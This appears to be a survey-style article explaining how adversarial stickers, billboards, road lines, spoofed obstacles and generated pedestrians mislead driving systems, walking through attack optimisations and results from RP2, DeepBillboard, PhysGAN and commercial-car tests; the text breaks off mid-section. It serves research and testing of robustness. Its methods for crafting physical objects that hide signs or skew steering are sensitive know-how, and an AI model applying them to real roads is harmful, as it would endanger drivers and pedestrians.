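# Attacking and testing self-driving systems with adversarial objects, virtual obstacles and generated pedestrians

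## How a driving system works and how an object can mislead it

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using data from cameras and other sensors. Neural networks, which learn their task from examples, do much of this work, but they can give badly wrong outputs for inputs that look harmless to a person. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model err in this way. On a road, the alteration is often a physical *adversarial object*, such as a printed pattern on a sign or an oddly shaped item in the lane. A *virtual obstacle* exists only in the sensor data. It is a *spoofed obstacle* if an attacker produces it from outside the car, for instance with a laser or a projector, and an *inserted obstacle* if a tester edits it into recorded or simulated data.

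Researchers have used adversarial objects, virtual obstacles and generated pedestrians both to find out what an attacker could do to a car and to measure how reliably a driving system turns sensor data into safe steering and braking. In both cases, the object affects the vehicle only through a chain of computations. The harm it does depends on where in that chain the error arises and how later steps handle it.

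### One frame through a modular stack

A *modular stack* divides driving into separate stages. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes the four stages of Autoware, an open-source platform that the company TIER IV first developed. Perception turns raw sensor data into a model of the surroundings, planning computes a path towards the destination as a series of waypoints, control converts the path into commands, and the vehicle stage carries them out. The car's new position, heading and speed then feed back into perception.

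Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb ahead of a self-driving car. The car's sensors capture a frame, made up of one camera image and one sweep of the laser sensor. The camera image goes to a detector, a neural network that outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. The software drops boxes whose score is too low.

The laser sensor, or lidar, fires pulses in many directions and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has come from a surface 30 metres away. One sweep produces a point cloud, which records three coordinates and the strength of the reflection for each point. Lidar measures distance directly and needs no daylight, but it doesn't record colour. A camera does, but the software has to infer distance from its images. *Sensor fusion* combines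 the two. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), distinguishes early fusion from late fusion. Early fusion merges low-level data, for instance by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image before any network extracts features. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches their bounding boxes when they overlap enough. A second sensor can catch an error in the first, but the designers need a rule for cases where the camera detector finds a pedestrian and the lidar detector does not, and an attacker can target that rule too.

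Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, trace lidar data through Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, as it stood at the time. The software first uses a detailed map to remove points that lie off the road. It sorts the remaining points within 60 metres into a flat grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight numbers for each cell, such as how many points it holds and how high the highest one is. A neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle, along with the obstacle's likely class and height. Ordinary code then keeps the cells that score above 0.5, groups them into clusters, discards clusters with low average confidence and draws a box around each one that remains. The next stage therefore receives a pedestrian only as a box with a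 position, a size and a label.

Before detected boxes influence the driving, a tracker links them across frames into trajectories, or tracks, usually with a Kalman filter. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works for camera systems. The filter uses an object's past position and velocity to predict where its box should be in the next frame. When a newly detected box overlaps that prediction well enough, the filter uses it to correct the estimate. To suppress flicker, the tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames, and ends a track only after the object has gone unmatched for a longer period. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, the settings that Jia and colleagues cite are 6 and 60 frames, or a fifth of a second and two seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about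 3 metres in the shorter interval and 28 in the longer. The tracker can therefore keep following an object through many missed detections, but it never starts a track for an object that the detector doesn't find.

A prediction module then estimates where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds, such as whether the pedestrian will stay at the kerb or step out. The planner chooses a trajectory that fits those forecasts, perhaps slowing down or moving over, and the controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Khan and colleagues stress that each stage relies on the previous one being correct, so a pedestrian the detector misses throughout is absent from every later calculation.

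### End-to-end models

An *end-to-end model* replaces most of this chain with one trained network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system whose overall training aims at the final driving output, whether a steering command or a planned path. Early versions mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Research models now mostly output a path, and many still contain recognisable pieces, such as an overhead map of occupied space or a set of detected objects. They differ from a modular stack in how they are trained. Engineers train a modular stack's detector to detect objects, and its score may not depend on whether a missed pedestrian was in the car's way. In an end-to-end model, training also adjusts the earlier layers to reduce errors in the final path. Two recent families start from networks built for other purposes.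 A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts from a network trained on images and text, and a *world-action model* (WAM) starts from one trained to generate video.

Such a model takes in the pixels of the same frame and outputs a handful of waypoints. It may never produce a box marked "pedestrian", so an engineer who wants to know whether the pedestrian affected the output has to check whether the path bends or shortens. When the model fails, it can be hard to tell which part was responsible. Guan and colleagues also warn that a jointly trained model may learn a shortcut, relying heavily on the car's current motion and making little use of the image.

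The network does not always control the wheels directly. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines complete driving programs written for CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. Many of them convert the waypoints into steering and throttle with a PID controller, a standard feedback formula that corrects according to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. As a safeguard, some programs steer towards the next GPS target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it. An object can therefore change the path the network plans without much changing the path the car drives.

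### An attack as an optimisation

Whichever design the attacker faces, there is something to choose: the colours of a poster, the shape of an object, the positions of false lidar points. Call the unaltered input x, the correct output y and the change δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the choice as a maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

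Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. L is the loss, an error measure that grows as the output moves away from y, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. A developer can use the same expression for defence by training the model to find the θ that keeps this worst-case loss small.

Laboratory work on images often defines S as the set of all changes that alter each pixel by no more than a tiny amount. Someone using a poster can change only the pixels it covers, but can give them any printable colour. The poster's fixed design also has to work at many distances, from many angles and in changing light. Researchers usually handle this by averaging the loss over many simulated views, a method known as expectation over transformation.

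An attacker who wants one particular wrong output minimises the distance between the system's output and that target instead. Wong and colleagues define one such measure for stopping a car and another for steering it. The stopping measure sums the waypoints' distances from the car, so minimising it shortens the planned path towards zero. The steering measure combines the gap between planned and desired speed with the gap between planned and desired angle.

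A model with three inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the inputs be the brightness of the left, middle and right of the road ahead, each between 0 and 1, and let the model compute

steering = 0.5 × left − 0.3 × middle − 0.2 × right

where a positive result turns the car to the right. On an evenly lit road with all three inputs at 0.4, the result is 0.20 − 0.12 − 0.08 = 0, and the car goes straight. Now allow the attacker to change each input by at most 0.1. Brightening all three by 0.1 achieves nothing, because the terms cancel again. The most damaging change follows the signs of the weights, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Here that means raising the left input and lowering the other two. Every term then pushes the same way, and the steering value becomes 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10.

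If the attacker instead uses a poster that covers only the right-hand region but can have any brightness, a black poster (0) gives a steering value of 0.08 and a white one (1) gives −0.12. With this S, the attacker can pull the car harder to the left than to the right, and the best brightness depends on which way the attacker wants the car to go.

The effect is modest with three inputs, but a camera image has far more, and their small contributions add up. With 30,000 inputs whose weights all have a size of 0.01, changing each input by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts the output by 0.3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.002.

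Real driving networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along attack directions than along random ones, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples exist because networks are nearly linear. The recipe still applies, but in small steps. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel would raise the loss, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, brings the result back inside S if it has left it, and repeats.

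### Aims, access and success

A *hiding attack* makes the system miss something real, such as a stop sign or the car in front. A *creation attack* makes it detect something that isn't there. Attacks on steering can instead shift the lane line that the software detects, or act directly on the output of an end-to-end model, so that the car leaves its lane. The main risks of hiding are a collision or a broken traffic rule. Creation can cause sudden braking, and *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of attacks on driving systems, adds that a lasting false obstacle or false red light can strand the car and block the traffic behind it. With the tracker thresholds given above, an attack that only adds or erases boxes must add a false box for 6 consecutive frames, but must erase a real one for 60 if the tracker already follows the object.

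The attacker needs the model's parameters to follow the gradient. *White-box* attacks assume that the attacker has them, and *black-box* attacks assume that the attacker does not. A black-box attacker can query the model many times and learn from its outputs, or can design the object against a substitute model and hope that it also misleads the target. Definitions vary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls anything between that and near-ignorance "grey-box". Wong and colleagues give their attacker the parameters of the camera network but no access to the controller or the GPS rules, so the attacker has white-box access to the model but not to the whole car. White-box tests have a logical advantage, even though they may look unrealistic for a commercial vehicle. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues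 (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

A reported success rate can refer to either the attacked component or the whole system. *Component-level success* means that the attacked model errs, for example that a detector misses a sign in a frame or a steering network outputs the wrong angle. *System-level success* means that the vehicle itself does something wrong, such as colliding or stopping for no reason. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, researchers have to run the full system with its control loop, on a real vehicle or in simulation, to establish system-level success. The two rates for the same attack can differ greatly.

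### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, the model runs on recorded data, so its output doesn't affect the next frame. The score is typically the distance between the model's path and the human driver's. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's output moves the car, and the next frame shows the view from the car's new position.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and a poster makes its model plan a path 2 degrees off course in every frame. In an open-loop test the error stays small and constant, because every new frame is taken from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test the car drifts sideways by about half a metre each second. After two seconds it is a metre out of position and its camera captures the poster from a different angle, at which the effect may grow or disappear, and only a closed-loop test can show which.

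Open-loop tests are still common because they use real images, are repeatable and need little computing power. Guan and colleagues note that they cannot measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can, but it needs more computing power and its images differ from real ones. Some benchmarks combine the two. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely through a simulation while the other road users replay recorded trajectories. Their behaviour is realistic until the tested car does something that would make a real driver brake, because the replayed drivers do not react to it.

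### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Machine learning uses the word "adversarial" in another sense as well, and the two meet in work on generated pedestrians. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image, sometimes real and sometimes generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks train on one quantity:

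V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is an average over real images x, and the second is an average over random z. Training adjusts D to raise V, which pushes its output towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. It adjusts G to lower V, which pushes G to produce images that D scores as real. For any given generator, the output of the best possible discriminator depends only on how common an image is in each source. If a kind of image is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones, the output is 0.75. In theory the game ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly, at which point the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image.

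That formula does not include a driving model. "Adversarial" here refers to a training method in which the discriminator is the adversary, while in "adversarial example" it refers to an intent to cause error. If a tester picks a GAN-made pedestrian at random and places it in a street scene, the result is synthetic test data. The pedestrian becomes adversarial in the second sense only if someone chooses it to make the driving model fail, for instance by searching through values of z until the planned path runs into the pedestrian. This search is the earlier maximisation, with S as the set of pedestrians the generator can produce.

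### Why attackers and testers use the same methods

The maximisation is the same for an attacker, who wants an object that makes the car fail, and a tester, who wants to know whether such an object exists. Random trials are unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding even one failure. A search guided by the gradient moves directly towards a failure. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) uses the self-driving car to illustrate why this search is worth doing even if nobody believes that a real attacker would try to cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues suspect that real adversaries have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

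Attackers and testers work under different constraints. An attacker has to make a physical object or signal work from outside the car, often without access to the model's parameters. A tester from the company that built the model can compute its gradients and edit an obstacle straight into the data. The tester can also run two versions of a scene that differ only in whether the object is present, a *counterfactual pair*, and so attribute a change in the planned path to the object. But the tester has to choose the set S so that the search covers real dangers without returning failures that no road would ever produce. Even with a well-chosen S, one failure proves that the system can fail but doesn't show how often it would fail in traffic, and a search that finds no failures may only have been too weak.

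## Altered images and stop signs, from 2013

Research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They searched for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

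Every pixel of the altered image x + r also had to stay within its valid range. Exact solutions are hard to compute for a neural network, so the researchers approximated them numerically. In one set of examples, the classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", although the changes were almost invisible.

Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. With handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network often misled another, even one trained on different images. In the digit experiments, the second network's error rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair of networks. Black-box attacks that use a substitute model rely on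 this transfer.

The sign rule of Goodfellow and colleagues, now called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation per image to search for a change that misleads a network. In a test on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

These experiments fed the altered pixels directly into the network. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to a classifier. Among the images that misled the classifier in digital form, they measured the share that it labelled correctly after printing and photographing, which they called the destruction rate. With pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 255, the rate was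 12.5 per cent for the fast method and 72.2 per cent for a slower, iterative method that aims at the least likely label. The iterative method was much stronger in digital form, but it relied on finer patterns, which the printer and camera tended to spoil.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that plain digital attacks stopped working once printed. Attacks whose search accounted for how the image would look after being printed and photographed still worked, and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero. Kurakin and colleagues had made no such adjustment, and had photographed the page roughly straight on in normal indoor light.

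### The 2017 dispute over distance

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that altered signs are largely harmless because a moving car's camera sees them from changing distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to mimic a full-size sign a few metres from a car. For an iterative attack on YOLO, a widely used detector, the destruction rate (the share of altered images that no longer fooled the detector once photographed) rose from 32 per cent at 0.5 metres to 86 per cent at 1.5 metres. They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector mislabelled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise handled the altered signs much like the unaltered ones.

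They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would still recognise the sign. They left open whether someone could design a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If no one could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The evidence was thinner than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28 per cent of the *unaltered* printed signs, so the comparison at that distance rests on few images. In one contrary result, a fast-method pattern computed against a sign classifier was more effective at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, probably because it was coarser. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues had computed each pattern for a single picture, without optimising it to work at any other distance.

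### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this objection with expectation over transformation, the averaging over simulated views mentioned earlier. They look for the altered object x′ that solves

maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], averaged over t drawn from T

T is a range of viewing conditions, such as distances, rotations and lighting, and t is one condition drawn at random from it. t(x′) is the picture a camera would record of the altered object x′ under that condition, and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label y*. The second term is a penalty, in which d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x, and λ sets the penalty's weight. At each step the computer draws a new batch of views and follows the gradient of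 the objective averaged over them.

A small example shows what the averaging does. Suppose an attacker can change the brightness of two patches on a sticker by a and b, each between −1 and 1. Close up, the camera separates the patches, and the wrong label's score rises by 2a − b. From far away, the patches blur together, and the score rises by 2a + 2b. The classifier switches to the wrong label if the score rises by at least 1.

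An attacker who considers only the close view picks a = 1 and b = −1. The rise is 3 close up but 0 from far away, so the attack fails at a distance. The average over both views is 2a + 0.5b, which is largest at a = b = 1. That choice gives a rise of 1 close up and 4 from far away, which flips the label in both views. The close-up rise is smaller than before, and Athalye and colleagues report a similar tradeoff in practice, where a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. A high average also does not guarantee success in every view.

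They tested the method on 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 96.4 per cent of cases on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and found that changing the viewpoint alone did not protect the classifier. In 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints, it labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice, and the baseball an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times.

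### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to road signs. Their method, RP2, minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

The mask M confines the change δ to chosen areas of the sign. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss J, which falls as the output of the classifier f gets closer to the target label y*. The images xᵢ include real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles and synthetic variations, and Tᵢ warps the stickers to fit the sign in each image. Eykholt and colleagues shaped some of the masks like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

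The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 and 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A classifier trained on American signs classified a stop sign bearing black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering produced that label from two-thirds of them. In a drive-by test, a car approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour, and the classifier processed every tenth frame. The black and white stickers produced the chosen label in 84.8 per cent of the processed frames, and a poster covering the whole sign produced it in every one. Against a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, stickers succeeded 80 per cent of the time in the stationary test and 87.5 per cent in the drive-by.

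These were white-box attacks on networks that Eykholt and colleagues had trained themselves. Some succeeded by narrow margins of confidence. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

### A cropped sign and a whole street

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiments. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

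Their explanation starts from the difference between a classifier and a detector. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each sign out of its frame by hand before classifying it. A close crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, looks much the same whether the car is near or far, so the cropping removed much of the variation that the stickers had supposedly survived. A detector has to find the sign in the whole street scene, and its boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled, with some of the surroundings included.

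Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops. The first classifier then gave the chosen label 70 per cent of the time, down from 100, but it still gave some wrong label 90 per cent of the time. Careful cropping therefore explains only part of the difference. Another likely cause is that the stickers were optimised against a small classifier, and Lu and colleagues tested them on very different networks. That test shows that the stickers transferred poorly, but it can't show that detectors are immune, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that they were.

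Two months later, three of the four sceptics made such an attack themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching a sign. A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in one image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign heavily. The three patterns they printed all worked reliably when added digitally to video, but two only occasionally fooled the detector on a real sign. The third and most extreme worked better, though the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped.

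Other groups soon confirmed that detectors were vulnerable. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP2 to detectors, using posters and stickers that kept a detector from recognizing a stop sign and other stickers that made it report one where there was none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also misled Faster R-CNN with printed signs, though it reported that a person would probably notice the alterations. By then, attacks had moved from the invisible changes of 2013 to conspicuous ones.

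That weakened the case for worrying about them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car must cope with a missing one anyway. This objection is strong against attacks that only aim to hide a sign, but weaker against attacks that are harder to notice or trace than a bag, such as graffiti-like stickers or the light-based attacks covered in the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022).

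### Tests on commercial cars

All these detectors and classifiers were research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. The attack succeeded against one system, so it doesn't show how many others share the weakness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they tested. They reproduced RP2 and two later hiding attacks, SIB and FTE, designing each against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They drove each car past each version three times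 and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car | Sign | Altered versions that hid the sign | Sign still stored after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for transfer between research models. The two successful attacks, one using RP2 and one using SIB, worked in all three runs. FTE hid nothing from any of the four cars, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

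The table's last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues showed a stationary car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These systems store the type and position of a detected sign until the car has passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a lost object within a few seconds. A creation attack therefore needs to succeed only once, while a hiding attack must prevent detection throughout the approach.

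To put numbers on this, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the system to detect and store a sign. If an attack succeeds in any given stretch with probability f, then

hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ
creation succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and creation about 97 per cent, while a frame-by-frame average would be 50 per cent for both. The full measure lets f vary with distance. By that measure, the success rate of white-box RP2 falls from a frame-by-frame average of 56.8 per cent to 6.6 per cent, FTE's from 47.5 to 5.2, and SIB's from 87.1 to 45.1. The creation version of SIB reaches 87.6 per cent, but Wang and colleagues did not try creation attacks on the commercial cars.

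RP2's attack hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Lu and colleagues had expected attacks on detectors to weaken with distance, but this one was weaker at close range. They were still right that a pattern that works only at some distances may not defeat the car, and a system that stores the signs it detects doesn't even need the majority vote they proposed.

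Storage cannot explain all the failures, however. Car 1 did not keep the stop sign in memory for even 20 seconds, the shortest interval tested, yet all six attacks on it failed. Poor transfer to an unknown model is the more likely reason for those failures. The formula also assumes that the stretches are independent. If a sticker tends to work or fail throughout an approach, hiding succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The test conditions also favoured the cars, because Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles an hour in a rooftop car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour, so it has about six times as many chances to detect the sign.

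A missing symbol on the dashboard doesn't necessarily mean the car will make a driving error, so *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) used closed-loop tests of stop-sign attacks.

### Patches that transfer between detectors

Attackers have since tried to improve transfer by designing one pattern against several models at once. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight given to each model during training so that neither dominated. They then tested the patch on SSD, a detector not used in training, by digitally adding it to the centre of objects in a standard collection of everyday photographs.

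They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how accurate its detections are. A patch in the middle of an object lowers this score just by covering part of it, so the fair comparison is with a plain patch. SSD scored 52.1 with a white patch, 37.5 with the best earlier patch in the comparison, and 32.1 with the new adversarial one. Transfer still weakened the attack, since a patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD together lowered SSD's score to 21.0.

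The result shows that a pattern can exploit weaknesses that different detectors share, but all three detectors were public research models. Zhu and colleagues show example images of patches in the CARLA simulator and on printed paper, but give no success rates for them. They did not test a commercial car.

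## Billboards and road markings that mislead steering networks, from 2017

A sign classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so an attack on it either changes the label or fails. A steering network outputs an angle on a continuous scale, with no sharp boundary between right and wrong values. Two good drivers may take the same bend at slightly different angles, and an error of one degree in one frame does no harm. The damage depends on the error's size, direction and duration. The simplest steering networks also process each frame independently, so the next correct output starts to undo a wrong one.

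This makes it harder to mislead a steering network with a printed object, which has to push the steering the same way in every frame while its image grows and shifts. Early testing tools avoided the problem. DeepXplore, from 2017, altered recorded images one at a time, sometimes adding black patches to the sky. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) objected that such changes may never occur in the physical world, and looked for something a tester could print.

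### One billboard for a whole approach

Zhou and colleagues chose billboards because anyone can rent one and few rules govern what it shows. They attacked four networks. Three were versions of Dave, a design by the chip company Nvidia that turns a single dashboard-camera image into a steering angle, and the fourth, Epoch, came from a public competition. The search looks for one pattern Δ that solves

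maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), Aᵢ)

where xᵢ is one frame of a recorded drive past the billboard, pᵢ projects the pattern onto the billboard as it appears in that frame, f is the steering network, Aᵢ is the correct angle and L measures the error. The idea resembles expectation over transformation, except that the views come from real drives.

A colour that turns the wheel left in a distant view may turn it right close up, so the best value for a pixel can differ between frames. For each frame, the algorithm therefore changes only the few billboard pixels that affect the steering most. If two frames still need different values for one pixel, it can pick the value that raises the total error most. It keeps a change if the total error rises, and occasionally when it doesn't, so that the search does not get stuck.

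In digital tests on seven recorded scenes, the highest average error was 41.93 degrees. One version of the Dave network erred by more than 16.7 degrees on average in every scene, while another version's average error ranged from 0.44 to 25.01 degrees depending on the scene. Zhou and colleagues attribute the second version's greater resistance partly to its training on images cropped to the road surface, which reduced the influence of a roadside billboard.

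They then printed the patterns, each designed to push the steering left or right, and mounted them beside a straight campus road. They filmed the approach at 20 miles an hour and used one of the Dave networks to compute steering angles from the footage.

| Light | Direction | Mean error expected | Mean error measured | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
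| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

All six patterns shifted the steering in the intended direction. The printed versions produced about a third to three-quarters of the effect the algorithm had predicted from its training videos. Across all conditions, 268 of 900 frames exceeded the threshold of 19.8 degrees.

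That threshold comes from a simple formula for how far a car leaves its track:

distance = v · i · sin(α′ − α)

Here v is the speed, i is how long the wrong angle lasts, α is the correct angle and α′ is the wrong one. At 20 miles an hour, an error of 19.8 degrees lasting a third of a second gives a deviation of one metre. The formula assumes the car immediately travels in the direction of the wrong angle. A real car takes time to turn its wheels and then follows a curve, so the formula overstates the danger of a brief error. The tests couldn't show this because they were all open-loop, meaning that a person drove the car and the network processed the video afterwards.

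### PhysGAN

The DeepBillboard patterns were bright and obviously strange. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, wanted a sign that a passer-by could not tell from an ordinary advertisement. They used a GAN and added the steering network to its training game. The total loss is

L_GAN + λ · β · exp(−(1/β) · l_f)

The discriminator compares each generated sign with the original advertisement, so the first term, L_GAN, pushes the generator towards signs that look like the original. The second term, l_f, is the difference between the steering network's outputs for the original video and for the same video with the new sign pasted in. Kong and colleagues measure this difference with the network's training loss, such as the squared error. The weight λ balances the two terms.

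The exponential turns the goal of a large steering error into a quantity the generator can minimise. The exponential term equals β when the steering doesn't change (l_f = 0) and falls towards zero as the error grows. With β = 10, the term is 3.7 at l_f = 10 and less than 0.1 at l_f = 50. Beyond that, a larger error barely lowers the term, so the generator can improve its score only by making the sign look more like the original.

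The target network's early layers extract features from a 20-frame video clip, and the generator turns these features into one sign. The program fits that sign to the original's four corners in every frame, then computes l_f. The method requires white-box access to the target network. The targets were Nvidia's Dave-2 and two networks from the Udacity driving competition, Cg23 and Rambo. Kong and colleagues had adapted all three to process clips and retrained them.

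On recorded data, the largest error was 21.85 degrees, for Rambo on a bend. With printed signs photographed from a moving car, it was 19.17 degrees, for Dave-2 and an imitation McDonald's advertisement. Each figure is the largest error in a single frame, according to the tables of Kong and colleagues, although their introduction calls both averages. The 20 errors for the printed McDonald's sign average 4.8 degrees, and those for an Apple sign average 7.2. In the scene with the 21.85-degree error, the root-mean-square error was about 12 degrees, so the average size of the errors was at most about 12 degrees.

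The large errors also came late, which weakens the result. For the McDonald's sign, the error stayed below 2.5 degrees in the first nine frames and exceeded 8 degrees only in the last six, when the car had almost reached the sign. A roadside object has the most influence shortly before it leaves the camera's view.

The comparison with simpler methods is more convincing. In one recorded scene, a sign designed from only the middle frame produced a root-mean-square error of about 4 degrees in Dave-2, compared with 10 for PhysGAN and 2 for the unaltered sign. With printed signs, an adapted version of the RP2 sticker method produced an error of 4.8 degrees and PhysGAN 8.6. Designing a sign for the car's whole approach therefore helped, although the signs were tuned to known networks and to footage of the same place.

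Like the DeepBillboard tests, these were all open-loop. Kong and colleagues also ran what they call an online test, in which a person drove at 5 miles an hour and copied the computed steering errors by hand, one frame per second. The car reached the kerb after 10 seconds with the PhysGAN sign and never reached it with the others. But it also strayed 0.47 metres from its path with the unaltered sign, which shows that steering by hand only roughly approximates a network in control.

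### Black lines in a simulator

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, let the network drive the car by moving the experiment into the CARLA simulator. They painted plain black lines on the road, which a human driver would take for skid marks or repairs. Their main target was a network trained to imitate human driving. It receives the camera image, the speed and a command such as "turn right", and outputs steering, throttle and brake. Some of the lines also misled a second network, trained by reinforcement learning.

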